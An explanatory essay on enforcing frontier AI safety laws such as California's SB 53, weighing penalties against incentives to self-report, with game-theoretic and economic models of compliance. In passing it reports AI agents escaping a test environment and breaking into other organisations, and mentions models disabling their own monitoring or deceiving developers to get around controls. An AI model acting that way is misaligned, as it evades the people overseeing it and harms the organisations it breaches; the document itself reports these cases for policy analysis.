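# Balancing punishment and cooperation in enforcing frontier AI safety rules

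## Why is it hard to punish a company that reports its own failure?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The few companies that train them are called developers in American laws and providers in European Union law. The EU regulates these companies through its AI Act, and California does so through a 2025 law, SB 53. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. All of these laws rely on the companies to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. If a regulator fines a company for something it reported, the company has a reason to be more careful in future but also a reason to report less.

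### What the rules ask of developers

All three state laws require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI. A developer must publish a safety plan that states which dangerous abilities it tests for, what result would count as alarming, and what it would then do. It must assess new models for severe risks, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and explain how it protects a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, against theft. It must also report serious incidents to a public authority.

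SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety plan, but the developer chooses the thresholds. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad practice, while late rules may leave society exposed. California therefore trusts companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies are supposed to check their claims. Besides helping with the emergency at hand, incident reports give legislators evidence they need for the next set of rules.

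*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General. California has since passed a law on independent bodies that can assess AI models, and its governor proposed going further in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), with mandatory outside testing during training, development and release. Until such a system is running, the state mostly knows only what developers choose to report in writing.

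### What the regulator cannot see

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe an "information deficit" between industry and government. They compare AI with aviation, where regulators may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and with finance, where regulators get privileged access to new products. They argue that without comparable information, officials cannot judge for themselves how risky a frontier model is.

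The deficit is largest for models that a developer uses only inside the company, because customers can't complain about them and outside researchers can't probe them. Yet these are often the models that matter most, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Developers tend to be the first users of their own best models, and they may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions, especially in tests meant to find the limits of what a model can do. In July 2026, agents escaped an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models behind those agents was unreleased.

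California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The state therefore reads a company's summary of its own assessment, and outside experts cannot check it for errors.

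A regulator can also learn of an incident from someone other than the developer. The chance of this happening if the developer stays silent is called the detection probability, and it varies a great deal with the kind of incident. If a model breaks into another company, that company may report it, but if a model switches off its own monitoring inside the developer's network, only employees will be in a position to notice. The public learned of recent incidents through independent research, AI companies' own disclosures, companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

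### The two effects of a fine

A penalty gives companies a reason to follow the rules, but when a regulator relies on them to report their own breaches, it also gives them a reason not to report.

In the first year of a reporting law, staff at Alder, an invented developer, find ten incidents in which a model got round a safeguard during internal tests, and Alder reports all ten. The regulator blames careless containment and fines the company $5 million. Alder's engineers rebuild the test environment, and in the second year the number of incidents falls to eight. But Alder's lawyers now review every case before anyone writes to the regulator, and the company reports only the three that outsiders have noticed or probably will.

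Reported incidents at Alder have fallen by 70 per cent, but actual incidents have fallen by only 20 per cent. Five incidents remain unknown outside Alder, and if one of them came from a flaw in testing software that other developers also use, the regulator cannot warn those developers. The fine did make Alder safer, but the regulator can no longer tell from the number of reports how much of the drop is due to greater care and how much to unreported incidents. Other developers who read about the fine may start sending their reports through lawyers too.

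How much a fine discourages reporting depends on how likely outsiders are to discover the failure themselves. If outsiders had been certain to notice all eight incidents, Alder would have gained nothing by staying silent, and the regulator could have fined it while losing little information.

Alder has more to fear than a fine. Kolt and colleagues note that a report may give away commercial secrets, damage the company's reputation, expose it to legal liability, or put it at a disadvantage against rivals who report nothing. These losses come from disclosure itself, whatever the regulator does. Arnold and Llerena add that, as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will draw more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Because companies have these other reasons to stay silent, a regulator that never fined anyone would still miss some incidents.

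### Incident, breach, silence and falsehood

Public argument about "violations" by AI companies often runs together four things that call for different responses.

| Term | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | A model caused harm, or escaped or defeated a safeguard | An agent leaves its test environment and reads files on another company's server |
| Breach of a rule | The developer did something the law forbids, or left out something it requires | The safety plan promised a test before internal use, and the developer skipped it |
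| Failure to report | The developer had a duty to give notice and missed the deadline or stayed silent | Staff confirm a reportable incident and nobody tells the authority |
| False or partial report | The developer gave notice but misstated or omitted something important | The notice leaves out that staff had seen the same behaviour a month earlier |

A developer can follow every rule and still have an incident, because its model may behave in ways that nobody foresaw. It can also breach a rule, for example by skipping a test, without an incident following. When an incident does occur, the developer may have no duty to report it. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold of SB 53, as Pho (2026) wrote in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in *Do AI companies have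 to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the United States has no broad legal requirement for developers to publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour before it has caused concrete harm.

SB 53 largely avoids punishing a large developer just for having an incident. The developer risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or precautions, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own safety plan. In practice, incidents and violations are harder to separate, because an honest account of how a model escaped may be the best available proof that the developer ignored its plan. A company that reports an incident may therefore be confessing to a violation, and it often has to decide whether to report before it knows if it committed one.

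Hiding a failure or lying about it is different from the failure itself, because the offence lies entirely in the developer's own conduct. A heavy fine for concealment gives a company no reason to conceal, as long as the regulator has some chance of finding out. But regulators need to tolerate some errors in reports. Kolt and colleagues note that misreporting can be accidental or deliberate, and first accounts of a complicated failure are often wrong. SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a regulator punished every mistake, developers would wait to report until they were certain, and the warning would come late.

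### Penalties and safety orders

A penalty is a fine or other measure meant to punish or deter, while a safety order is an instruction to stop, fix or restrict something to prevent harm. For example, in November 2026 the Governor of California recommended giving the state the power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Such an order requires no finding of fault, so even a blameless developer must switch off a dangerous model. The reason for the order ends once the danger has passed.

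A regulator can reasonably promise a smaller fine, or none, to a developer that reports its own failure, but it cannot reasonably promise to leave a dangerous model running. The promise may therefore do little to reassure the developer, because taking a popular model offline for a week could easily cost more than the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53. Fear of a safety order can discourage reports even when the regulator has promised leniency on fines.

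### Why a legal duty does not settle the matter

Making companies report their failures helps, but a compulsory report still depends on three decisions inside the company.

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that does not look for incidents will have few to report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the OpenAI break-in became public in the summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had not come to light before. This suggests that at least some of those incidents could have been found earlier. Badly designed duties can make developers even less likely to look. Kolt and colleagues warn that an obligation to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Arnold and Llerena describe the same danger where a duty to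 report arises only from a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, because the company then does best by assessing carelessly or not at all.

A company also has to decide whether what it found counts as a reportable incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as well as events that did harm, and notes that there was no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025. SB 53 is much narrower. Three of its four reportable categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot know whether those conditions hold until it has investigated, even though the point of a report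 is to produce that knowledge. In a borderline case, a company can honestly conclude that it has nothing to report, and fining companies for the incidents they report makes that conclusion more attractive.

Finally, someone has to report the failure and decide when to do so and how much to disclose. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its own investigation first. Even a prompt report can lack detail. California's form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether internal use was involved. A developer could answer truthfully and still tell the regulator little about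 the cause.

### Capture and silence

People who favour leniency and people who favour severity are each worried about something real.

Leniency risks capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. If a regulator always forgives companies that report their failures, they may treat reporting as permission to break the rules, and developers that spent heavily on prevention will see little reason to have done so. Frontier AI looks prone to capture because expertise is scarce. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and one the Californian office that receives incident reports. These moves don't prove impropriety, but they do mean that regulators and developers draw on the same few people. Politicians also dislike amnesties. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, refused to make the government a liability shield for AI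 companies, as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*.

Severe penalties could lead companies to stay silent about their failures, and Alder's second year shows how. Because of this risk, GovAI recommends trials of safe harbours, which promise no penalty or a smaller one to companies that meet stated conditions, to encourage early and candid reports. It proposes them alongside wider reporting duties and independent investigations, so companies would still face scrutiny.

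The White House called for both accountability and leniency within a few weeks. In October 2026 its new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*), and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In November the White House's AI task force urged federal agencies to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cyber incidents in good faith (Newsroom America, 2026, *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push*). These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the October warning was for the developers of the models and the November advice concerned companies hit by AI-driven attacks.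 But a developer can also be the victim of such an attack, and would want to know which treatment to expect before reporting it. The best-known attempt to balance punishment and cooperation is the enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator begins with advice and turns to harsher measures only if the company does not cooperate.

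## What is responsive regulation, and has it held up when tested?

Responsive regulation is the theory behind the enforcement pyramid. Two arguments support it, one assuming that companies care only about money and the other that many of the people who run them also want to obey the law. Much of the theory's appeal is that both arguments lead to the same advice.

### Enforcement as a repeated game

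Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, made the economic argument by modelling enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, where two parties would both gain from cooperating, but each does better in a single encounter by taking advantage of the other. A firm can comply with the purpose of a rule or evade it. An agency can overlook technical breaches or insist on the letter of the rule.

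The figures start from two pollution cases in California. In one district, the agency let a firm change its production process instead of installing the scrubber the law required, and emissions fell further at lower cost. In another, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it at minimal efficiency. Scholz put rough numbers on these two outcomes and made up the other two.

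| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons of pollution cut; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons cut; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons cut; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons cut; firm pays $3 million |

The complying firm pays $4 million under a strict agency because it has already paid for most of its own improvements when the agency demands the scrubber as well. In any single year, whatever the other side does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict. So the firm evades and the agency is strict, and they end up with 75 tons and a $3 million bill when cooperation would have given them 100 tons and a $2 million bill.

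The result can change if the two sides meet every year and the agency plays tit for tat. The agency is flexible in the first year. In each later year, it is strict if the firm evaded the year before and flexible if the firm complied. A firm that evades saves $1 million once and then faces a strict agency. Whether evading is worthwhile depends on the weight, *w*, that the firm gives to next year's costs relative to this year's. This weight combines the firm's discount rate with its estimate of the chance of another round.

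A firm that always complies pays 2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + …, or 2/(1 − *w*) million dollars. A firm that always evades pays 1 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 1 + 3*w*/(1 − *w*) million. Always complying is cheaper than always evading or alternating between the two whenever *w* is above 0.5. Scholz took a typical cost of capital of 20 per cent to imply a *w* of 0.8. At that value, permanent compliance costs $10 million in present value, alternating costs about $11.7 million, and permanent evasion costs $13 million.

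On the same figures, the agency also has to forgive firms that return to compliance. If it does, a firm that evaded last year and now complies pays $4 million for one strict year and $2 million a year after that. The total is $12 million, less than the $15 million that continued evasion would cost. If the agency stayed strict forever, the returning firm would pay $20 million, so it would do better to keep evading.

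Scholz also drew on computer tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod played game theorists' strategies against each other for about 200 rounds. Tit for tat did consistently well because it got many different opponents to cooperate. Its simplicity also helps, because a firm can quickly work out what will trigger strict treatment and what will end it.

Agencies also save money by going easy on firms that comply. In a hypothetical example from Scholz, OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, can spend either $300 or $1,000 on a firm. The extra $700 buys $800 of social benefit if the firm is evasive, but only $600 if it is more compliant.

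All this depends on each side knowing, by the end of a round, what the other did, and regulators of frontier AI often won't know. If we add a detection probability to the pollution figures and keep *w* at 0.8, a firm does better by always evading than by always complying unless the agency detects more than 62.5 per cent of evasions. Scholz was aware of this danger. Many OSHA inspectors had told researchers about firms that secretly broke the rules once friendly inspections had become routine.

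The firm must also expect to meet the regulator again. If it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that this round is the last, its *w* drops from 0.8 to 0.48 and evasion becomes the better choice. A developer that is running out of money, or that believes the race for the best model will be over in two years, may reason this way.

### The case from conscience

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) accepted Scholz's conclusion but doubted that money explains everything companies do. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Managers quite often took costly steps to comply even when they faced almost no risk of punishment, and some told researchers they did so because it was the law. But the same manager could follow the law carefully one month and cut costs ruthlessly the next.

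Regulators who treat well-meaning people as cheats may lose their goodwill. Some nursing home administrators said inspectors who always assumed the worst were demoralising. But an agency that only ever persuades lets dishonest firms get away with breaking the rules and makes honest ones feel foolish for complying. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and 75 per cent would obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was convincing. This was one official's judgement, not a measurement, but it explains why punishing one firm can affect whether others comply.

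An inspector's manner also affects what they learn. Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspectors who behaved like tough law enforcers got little information, while friendly ones got tips they could later use to enforce the law. Staff gave a useful tip at nearly every nursing home inspection. But the informants had a reason to talk only because the agency sometimes punished people and they expected cooperation to protect them. For a regulator that depends on self-reports, this suggests that leniency towards those who come forward works best when those who don't risk punishment.

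### The enforcement pyramid, level by level

Ayres and Braithwaite's example pyramid has six levels and would suit workplace safety or nursing homes. Inspectors begin with persuasion. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter. Further resistance brings a civil fine, then criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown or suspension of the firm's licence, and finally permanent loss of the licence. The width of each level represents its share of enforcement activity, so most cases should end at the bottom. When a firm reforms, the regulator moves back down.

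The levels work in different ways. Persuasion appeals to people's sense of responsibility, while fines and prosecutions give a calculating firm a financial reason to comply. If neither works, suspension and revocation prevent the firm from doing further harm.

A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. The government first lets the industry regulate itself. If that fails, the government makes each company write its own rules, which the state then enforces. The third level is detailed government rules, with regulators deciding whether to punish violations. At the top level, punishment for breaking such rules is automatic. An industry association that fears the next level has a reason to discipline its own members.

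A tall pyramid is supposed to produce gentle regulation, because firms settle early when they believe that resisting will lead to severe penalties. But the agency also needs smaller penalties for smaller breaches. If it can only take a television station off the air or do nothing, the station knows that the agency will do nothing about most offences, since politicians and the public would not accept the penalty. The agency also needs to make delay expensive, because otherwise a firm can save money by dragging out negotiations even when compliance would cost it little.

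Ayres and Braithwaite found some support in a study of 96 Australian regulators. One group, which they call "benign big guns", had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over other banks, and the broadcasting tribunal could revoke licences, yet both relied mostly on quiet pressure. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that they could not measure how effective these agencies were from the data. The pattern could mean that big threats made punishment unnecessary, or that powerful regulators had become too friendly with their industries to punish anyone.

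Some agencies rely on bluff. The sociologist Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors who persuaded firms that prosecution would be terrible, although the actual fines were tiny. A single determined firm with good lawyers could have exposed the bluff. In Ayres and Braithwaite's view, OSHA made the opposite mistake by annoying firms with a constant stream of small fines while having no frightening penalty in reserve. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation could leave California without a frightening penalty too, since a very large developer could pay it many times over.

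### Rules that companies write and the state enforces

The second level of the industry pyramid, enforced self-regulation, resembles some of the new AI laws. Under enforced self-regulation, each company writes safety rules for its own circumstances and submits them to a regulator, who approves them or sends them back as too weak. Public-interest groups may comment. The company sets up an internal group to enforce the rules, and government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough. Breaking the approved rules is an offence.

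Ayres and Braithwaite give two reasons for this arrangement. Companies can revise their own rules faster than legislatures can revise general ones, which matters when technology changes quickly. Company inspectors also know where to look. The quality manager of one drug company suspected that laboratory staff would dismiss a weak test result as a mistake and record the product as full strength. The manager slipped weak samples into the tests to see whether staff would catch them, which government inspectors had no legal authority to do.

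A company that knows where to look for problems may still be unwilling to act on them, so the proposal requires the head of compliance to tell the regulator whenever management overrules the internal group, and makes failing to do so a crime. This places the duty to report on an individual who risks prosecution, as well as on a company that may treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

According to work by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, which Ayres and Braithwaite cite, making a uniform standard stricter improves the performance of firms that comply, but more firms decide that it is cheaper to risk the penalty. Beyond some point, overall performance gets worse. That point differs between firms, so a regulator can demand more from those that can comply cheaply, though rules that vary from firm to firm can look unfair.

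### A third party to prevent capture

Repeated contact between regulators and companies makes cooperation possible but also makes capture easier. Among the 96 Australian regulators, those that avoided prosecution tended to oversee few companies in a single industry, send the same inspectors back to the same companies, and hire many inspectors from the industry. Frontier AI already fits much of this description. Agencies often respond to the risk of capture by rotating staff or limiting their discretion, but both measures weaken the relationships that cooperation depends on.

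Ayres and Braithwaite propose making a public-interest group a full participant in regulation alongside the regulator and the company, which they call tripartism. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. It could act against the company directly or put pressure on a regulator who let a serious breach pass. Other groups would compete for its place, which should make it harder to capture. The group need not be a charity, since a trade union can fill the role for workplace safety, and Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that an association of car rental firms could fill it for car quality.

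Businesses that buy frontier models, or companies that rogue AI agents have broken into, might play this role. Their main difficulty would be getting information. California keeps developers' summaries of their internal risk assessments confidential, and some incident reports could help an attacker. A third party would probably have to get security clearance or accept a duty of secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to judge whether it was doing its job.

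### How Braithwaite developed the theory

Braithwaite later put more weight on conversation and support. An article from IIRP, a graduate school for restorative practices, draws heavily on his 2011 essay "The Essence of Responsive Regulation". The article recommends that regulators ask open questions and listen carefully, so that people commit to change for their own reasons. When someone resists, the regulator should make clear, without arguing combatively, that it will stay with the problem until someone fixes it.

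Braithwaite's web page *Responsive regulation* describes two further changes. The pyramid of sanctions now has a pyramid of supports beside it. Braithwaite also added a pyramid in which escalation works through networks, because governments in poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations. A small state AI office facing a global company may have a similar problem. Braithwaite's *Street-Level Meta-Strategies* (2021) defines responsive regulation as a way of moving among strategies rather than choosing the best one.

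This flexibility makes the theory easier to apply and harder to disprove. If a regulator escalates and fails, a defender can usually say that it escalated too early, too late or in the wrong way. Ayres and Braithwaite said in 1992 that responsive regulation was not a clearly defined programme. Researchers must first decide which version of it to test.

### What the tests found

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, distinguished two versions of responsive regulation. One is tit for tat, and the other draws on restorative justice, in which the people involved in a wrong discuss how to repair it. They measured how Australian firms saw the competition regulator's reactions, and their own counter-reactions, at each stage of an investigation.

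They found little sign that tit for tat was happening. Where it did happen, there was a little evidence that it changed firms' behaviour as the theory predicts, but not their attitudes. There was clearer evidence that the restorative version had the predicted effect on attitudes, but it did not have the predicted effect on behaviour. Ayres and Braithwaite had hoped that a single strategy would do both. Because tit for tat was so rare, the study can show only so much about its effects, but the rarity does suggest that regulators find the strategy hard to carry out, or that firms do not notice when regulators use it.

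The data came from a survey of large Australian businesses, 999 of which replied in 2004 and 2005. In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) used the same survey to study how firms respond to a regulator's style. Allan Fels had chaired the regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, from 1995 to 2003, and had publicised its cases aggressively. He believed businesses had to fear the commission. Critics in big business said the publicity was unfair and would destroy their willingness to cooperate.

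Parker and Nielsen sorted the firms into those that saw the commission as threatening, those that saw it as unthreatening, and a minority that saw it as both strong and fair. Fear alone had some influence on how firms managed compliance. Firms that saw the commission as strong and fair tended to manage compliance better and also to have better attitudes. However, a firm's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the commission.

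These results favour the theory, but they come from firms' own answers to a single questionnaire. Well-run firms may have thought the commission fair because their good compliance gave them an easier time with it. The survey also measured how firms organised their compliance work, and a firm with a good compliance department can still break the law. Studies that count violations before and after a penalty are better evidence on escalation, and most of them come from environmental enforcement.

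Reviews of the wider literature are inconclusive. The Chair in Regulatory Practice at Victoria University of Wellington reviewed a broad range of international research because, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), nobody knew whether responsive regulation works better than the alternatives on average, or when it works best. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) concluded that it depends. Half of the positive findings were not quantified, and regulatory strategies are so hard to measure that comparing them directly is almost impossible. Etienne, writing in the magazine of a research centre at the London School of Economics, was more negative and cited several studies in which the theory had not worked as described. Braithwaite's web page lists other studies as evidence that responsive regulation is effective, including a 2016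 systematic review of research on corporate crime.

There is therefore reasonable evidence for the theory's claim that firms respond better to a regulator they consider both strong and fair, but much less for its claim that step-by-step escalation earns a regulator that reputation.

### When firms think the penalty is unfair

In a 2006 article, Christine Parker described one way escalation can fail, which she called the "compliance trap". A penalty is supposed to convey that the offence was morally wrong as well as punish the firm. If politicians and the public do not treat the offence as serious, firms see the penalty as unfair and resent the regulator, which then loses political support. But if the regulator avoids this conflict by being lenient, it fails to convey that the offence was wrong.

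Australian competition law shows how this can happen. Parker and Nielsen note that anti-competitive agreements were normal business practice before a 1974 law banned them. Decades later, some lawyers still complained that the commission used disproportionate force. Fels responded by seeking publicity, reasoning that public support would protect the commission from lobbying in private.

*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) suggests instead that tit for tat is more likely to succeed when the regulator can bring law and morality closer together. It distinguishes moral support for what the law requires, support for the legislature's authority, and agreement between legal and moral ideas of guilt. The suggestion is a hypothesis that combines earlier research, and acting on it would require more skill from inspectors.

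For AI incidents, the agreement about guilt may be the hardest to get. Engineers may accept that a company deserves punishment for lying about an escaped agent, but not for an escape that nobody could have foreseen. Penalizing concealment and false statements first would therefore be less likely to cause resentment than penalizing companies for having an incident.

### When the ladder does not fit the firm

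Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, compare the pyramid with other approaches to enforcement. One starts from an organisation's reasons for breaking the rule, and another, risk-based regulation, directs effort to where the danger is greatest. Baldwin and Black object that a regulator must respond to more than a firm's most recent behaviour, because firms have mixed motives, risks change, and many regulators have few resources.

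Ayres and Braithwaite built their case on firms' mixed motives, so part of this objection was familiar to them. They argued that a regulator who cannot tell what drives a firm should try persuasion first and learn from the response. The weakness of this reply is that learning this way takes time. If a firm broke a rule because its staff did not know how to comply, they will not learn how from a warning letter and a fine. Ayres and Braithwaite would offer such a firm expert advice, but then the regulator has to find out why the breach happened before choosing a response, much as the rival approach recommends.

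They argue that persuasion takes few resources, whereas a mining inspectorate that prefers to punish will spend more time in court than in mines. The regulator still needs enough money to win an occasional court case, or companies won't believe its threats. It also needs enough experts to tell whether a company's explanation is true, and in frontier AI they may be harder to find than the money.

*Prospects for Scalability* (2013) examines whether responsive regulation, a theory about the relationship between a regulator and a firm, can work in fields with many parties, such as global finance. It concludes that the theory would need additional regulatory tools. Frontier AI is closer to the theory's original setting, because a regulator can know each of a handful of developers well. But there are many parties again once thousands of other businesses build products on those developers' models.

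### When the first failure may be a disaster

Under tit for tat, a firm can gain from cheating once before the agency retaliates. In Scholz's example, the public loses 50 tons of pollution reduction for one year, and the agency has many later years to make up for it. If the first evasion could help someone build a biological weapon, the agency may have no way to make up for the harm. Ayres and Braithwaite also advise regulators to give firms time to comply before each move up the pyramid, which is poor advice when a dangerous model is running.

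They admit that persuasion will fail with a firm that cares only about profit and does not expect to meet the regulator again, and that a firm that is neither responsible nor rational may have to lose its licence. Their "benign big guns" also included drug and vehicle regulators that could keep a product off the market. These regulators checked products in advance, using their strongest power before any failure occurred, and could then be gentle in everyday dealings.

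Distinguishing penalties from safety orders answers much of the objection. A regulator can order a developer to switch off a dangerous model immediately and still begin with persuasion in responding to the company's conduct. The pyramid guides the response to conduct but offers little help with safety orders, because their speed should depend on the danger, not on how cooperative the company has been.

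### How closely do AI rules follow the theory?

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend an approach to frontier AI that is close to enforced self-regulation. They advise lawmakers to begin with broad principles and make the rules more specific over time. Meanwhile, regulators and third parties should closely oversee how developers comply, and government should urgently build up expertise. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but lack the right incentives, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

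SB 53 follows part of this model. It holds large developers to their own safety plans but doesn't require a regulator to approve them first, whereas in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme an official could send a weak plan back for revision. A developer that promises less under SB 53 has fewer commitments it can violate and fewer violations to admit when it reports an incident.

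## When does it pay a company to report itself?

Responsive regulation does not specify how much more leniently a regulator should treat a company that reports a failure than one that hides it. Economists have tried to work this out by comparing what a company loses by reporting with what it can expect to lose by staying silent.

### The basic bargain

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard model. A company that breaks a rule and stays silent pays a penalty *S* if the regulator catches it, which happens with probability *p*, so silence costs *pS* on average. A company that reports pays a smaller penalty, *r*, for certain. If it cares only about average costs, it reports whenever *r* ≤ *pS*.

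If the full penalty *S* is $1 million and the chance of being caught *p* is 0.3, a company that stays silent will pay $300,000 on average. The regulator can fine a company that reports itself as much as $300,000, a discount of at least $700,000, without leaving it worse off on average than if it had stayed silent.

If the regulator charges exactly $300,000, the discount does not weaken deterrence. A company deciding whether to break the rule expects to lose $300,000 whether it later reports or not, just as it did before the regulator offered a discount. But the regulator saves money because it does not need to investigate companies that have confessed. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies break a rule and each check costs $100,000. Without self-reports, checking 30 per cent of the companies costs $3 million. If the 20 report themselves, the regulator checks 30 per cent of the other 80, which costs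 $2.4 million.

The regulator still has to check the companies that report nothing. When Kaplow and Shavell extended the model to breaches of different seriousness, these companies were the most likely to be checked. If the regulator stopped checking them because reports were arriving steadily, it would soon receive fewer reports.

The discount should also shrink as evidence builds up. If a whistleblower's documents raise *p* to 0.8, the regulator can set the penalty for a self-reported violation at $800,000, up from $300,000 a month earlier. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small to persuade anyone with a low chance of being caught to report. A company that dislikes risk would accept a smaller discount, since it would pay somewhat more than $300,000 to avoid the uncertainty.

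### Costs other than the fine

Disclosure itself also brings collateral costs, such as lawsuits, other agencies' investigations, lost customers and revenue lost to a safety order. If *c* stands for these costs after a report and *d* for the same costs after someone else exposes the failure, a company does better by reporting when

*r* + *c* ≤ *p*(*S* + *d*).

Usually *d* is larger than *c*, because customers and courts tend to react badly to a cover-up. But the company incurs *c* for certain and *d* only if it is caught.

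Suppose the regulator offers a full amnesty, so *r* is zero. The company would face collateral costs of $5 million if it reported and $8 million if it were exposed. With *p* at 0.3 and *S* at $1 million as before, the expected cost of staying silent is 0.3 × (1 + 8), or $2.7 million. Even with the amnesty, the company saves $2.3 million on average by staying silent.

The regulator could raise the detection probability. Reporting becomes cheaper once 9*p* exceeds 5, so *p* must be above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. It could instead raise the penalty for silent companies. At *p* = 0.3, *S* + 8 must exceed 5/0.3, so *S* must be above about $8.7 million. The regulator could also combine the two remedies.

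| Chance of detection if the company stays silent | Penalty on a silent company at which reporting breaks even |
|---|---|
| 10% | $42 million |
| 20% | $17 million |
| 30% | $8.7 million |
| 40% | $4.5 million |
| 50% | $2 million |
| 56% | $1 million |
| 62.5% | None needed |

These dollar figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. When detection is unlikely, the penalty needed to induce reporting is very large, and a modest improvement in detection reduces it a great deal. Raising the chance of detection from 20 to 40 per cent encourages reporting as much as adding $12.5 million to the fine. Whistleblower protection and outside testing may therefore encourage self-reporting more than a higher maximum penalty would.

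A legislature can raise *S* without making self-reporting more expensive, because *S* can include a separate penalty for concealment. The regulator can also try to reduce *c*, for example by keeping reports confidential. In this example, it would have to bring *c* below $2.7 million.

### The value of an early repair

*Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) added clean-up to the calculation. In the model, a company that reports itself cleans up straight away, while a company that stays silent cleans up only if the regulator catches it. If a $1 million repair prevents $6 million of harm, a prompt repair gains society $5 million. If the regulator catches only 30 per cent of silent companies, the average gain from each silent company is at most $1.5 million. Each report therefore gains society at least $3.5 million more than silence would, in addition to any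 saving on investigations.

This argument needs some adjustment for AI. A developer whose agent escapes from a test will often repair the test environment even if it tells no one, because it does not want another escape. The harm from its silence then falls on others, such as a company whose stolen passwords still work.

### Companies that prefer not to look

Kaplow and Shavell assume that a company knows what it has done. In *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), the company has to investigate to find out, and the investigation can be used against it. For example, the Coors Brewing Company learned from a costly review of its Colorado brewery that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the review.

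In an example from Pfaff and Sanchirico, the regulator detects a problem 30 per cent of the time if the company has investigated and 15 per cent of the time if it has not, because an investigation leaves documents and witnesses. Suppose the problem does $300,000 of harm and would cost $200,000 to fix. With a $1 million fine, a company that knows about the problem expects to pay $300,000 if it does nothing, so it has the right incentive to fix it. But a company that never investigates expects to pay only $150,000, so it does better to remain ignorant than to pay for an investigation and the repair.

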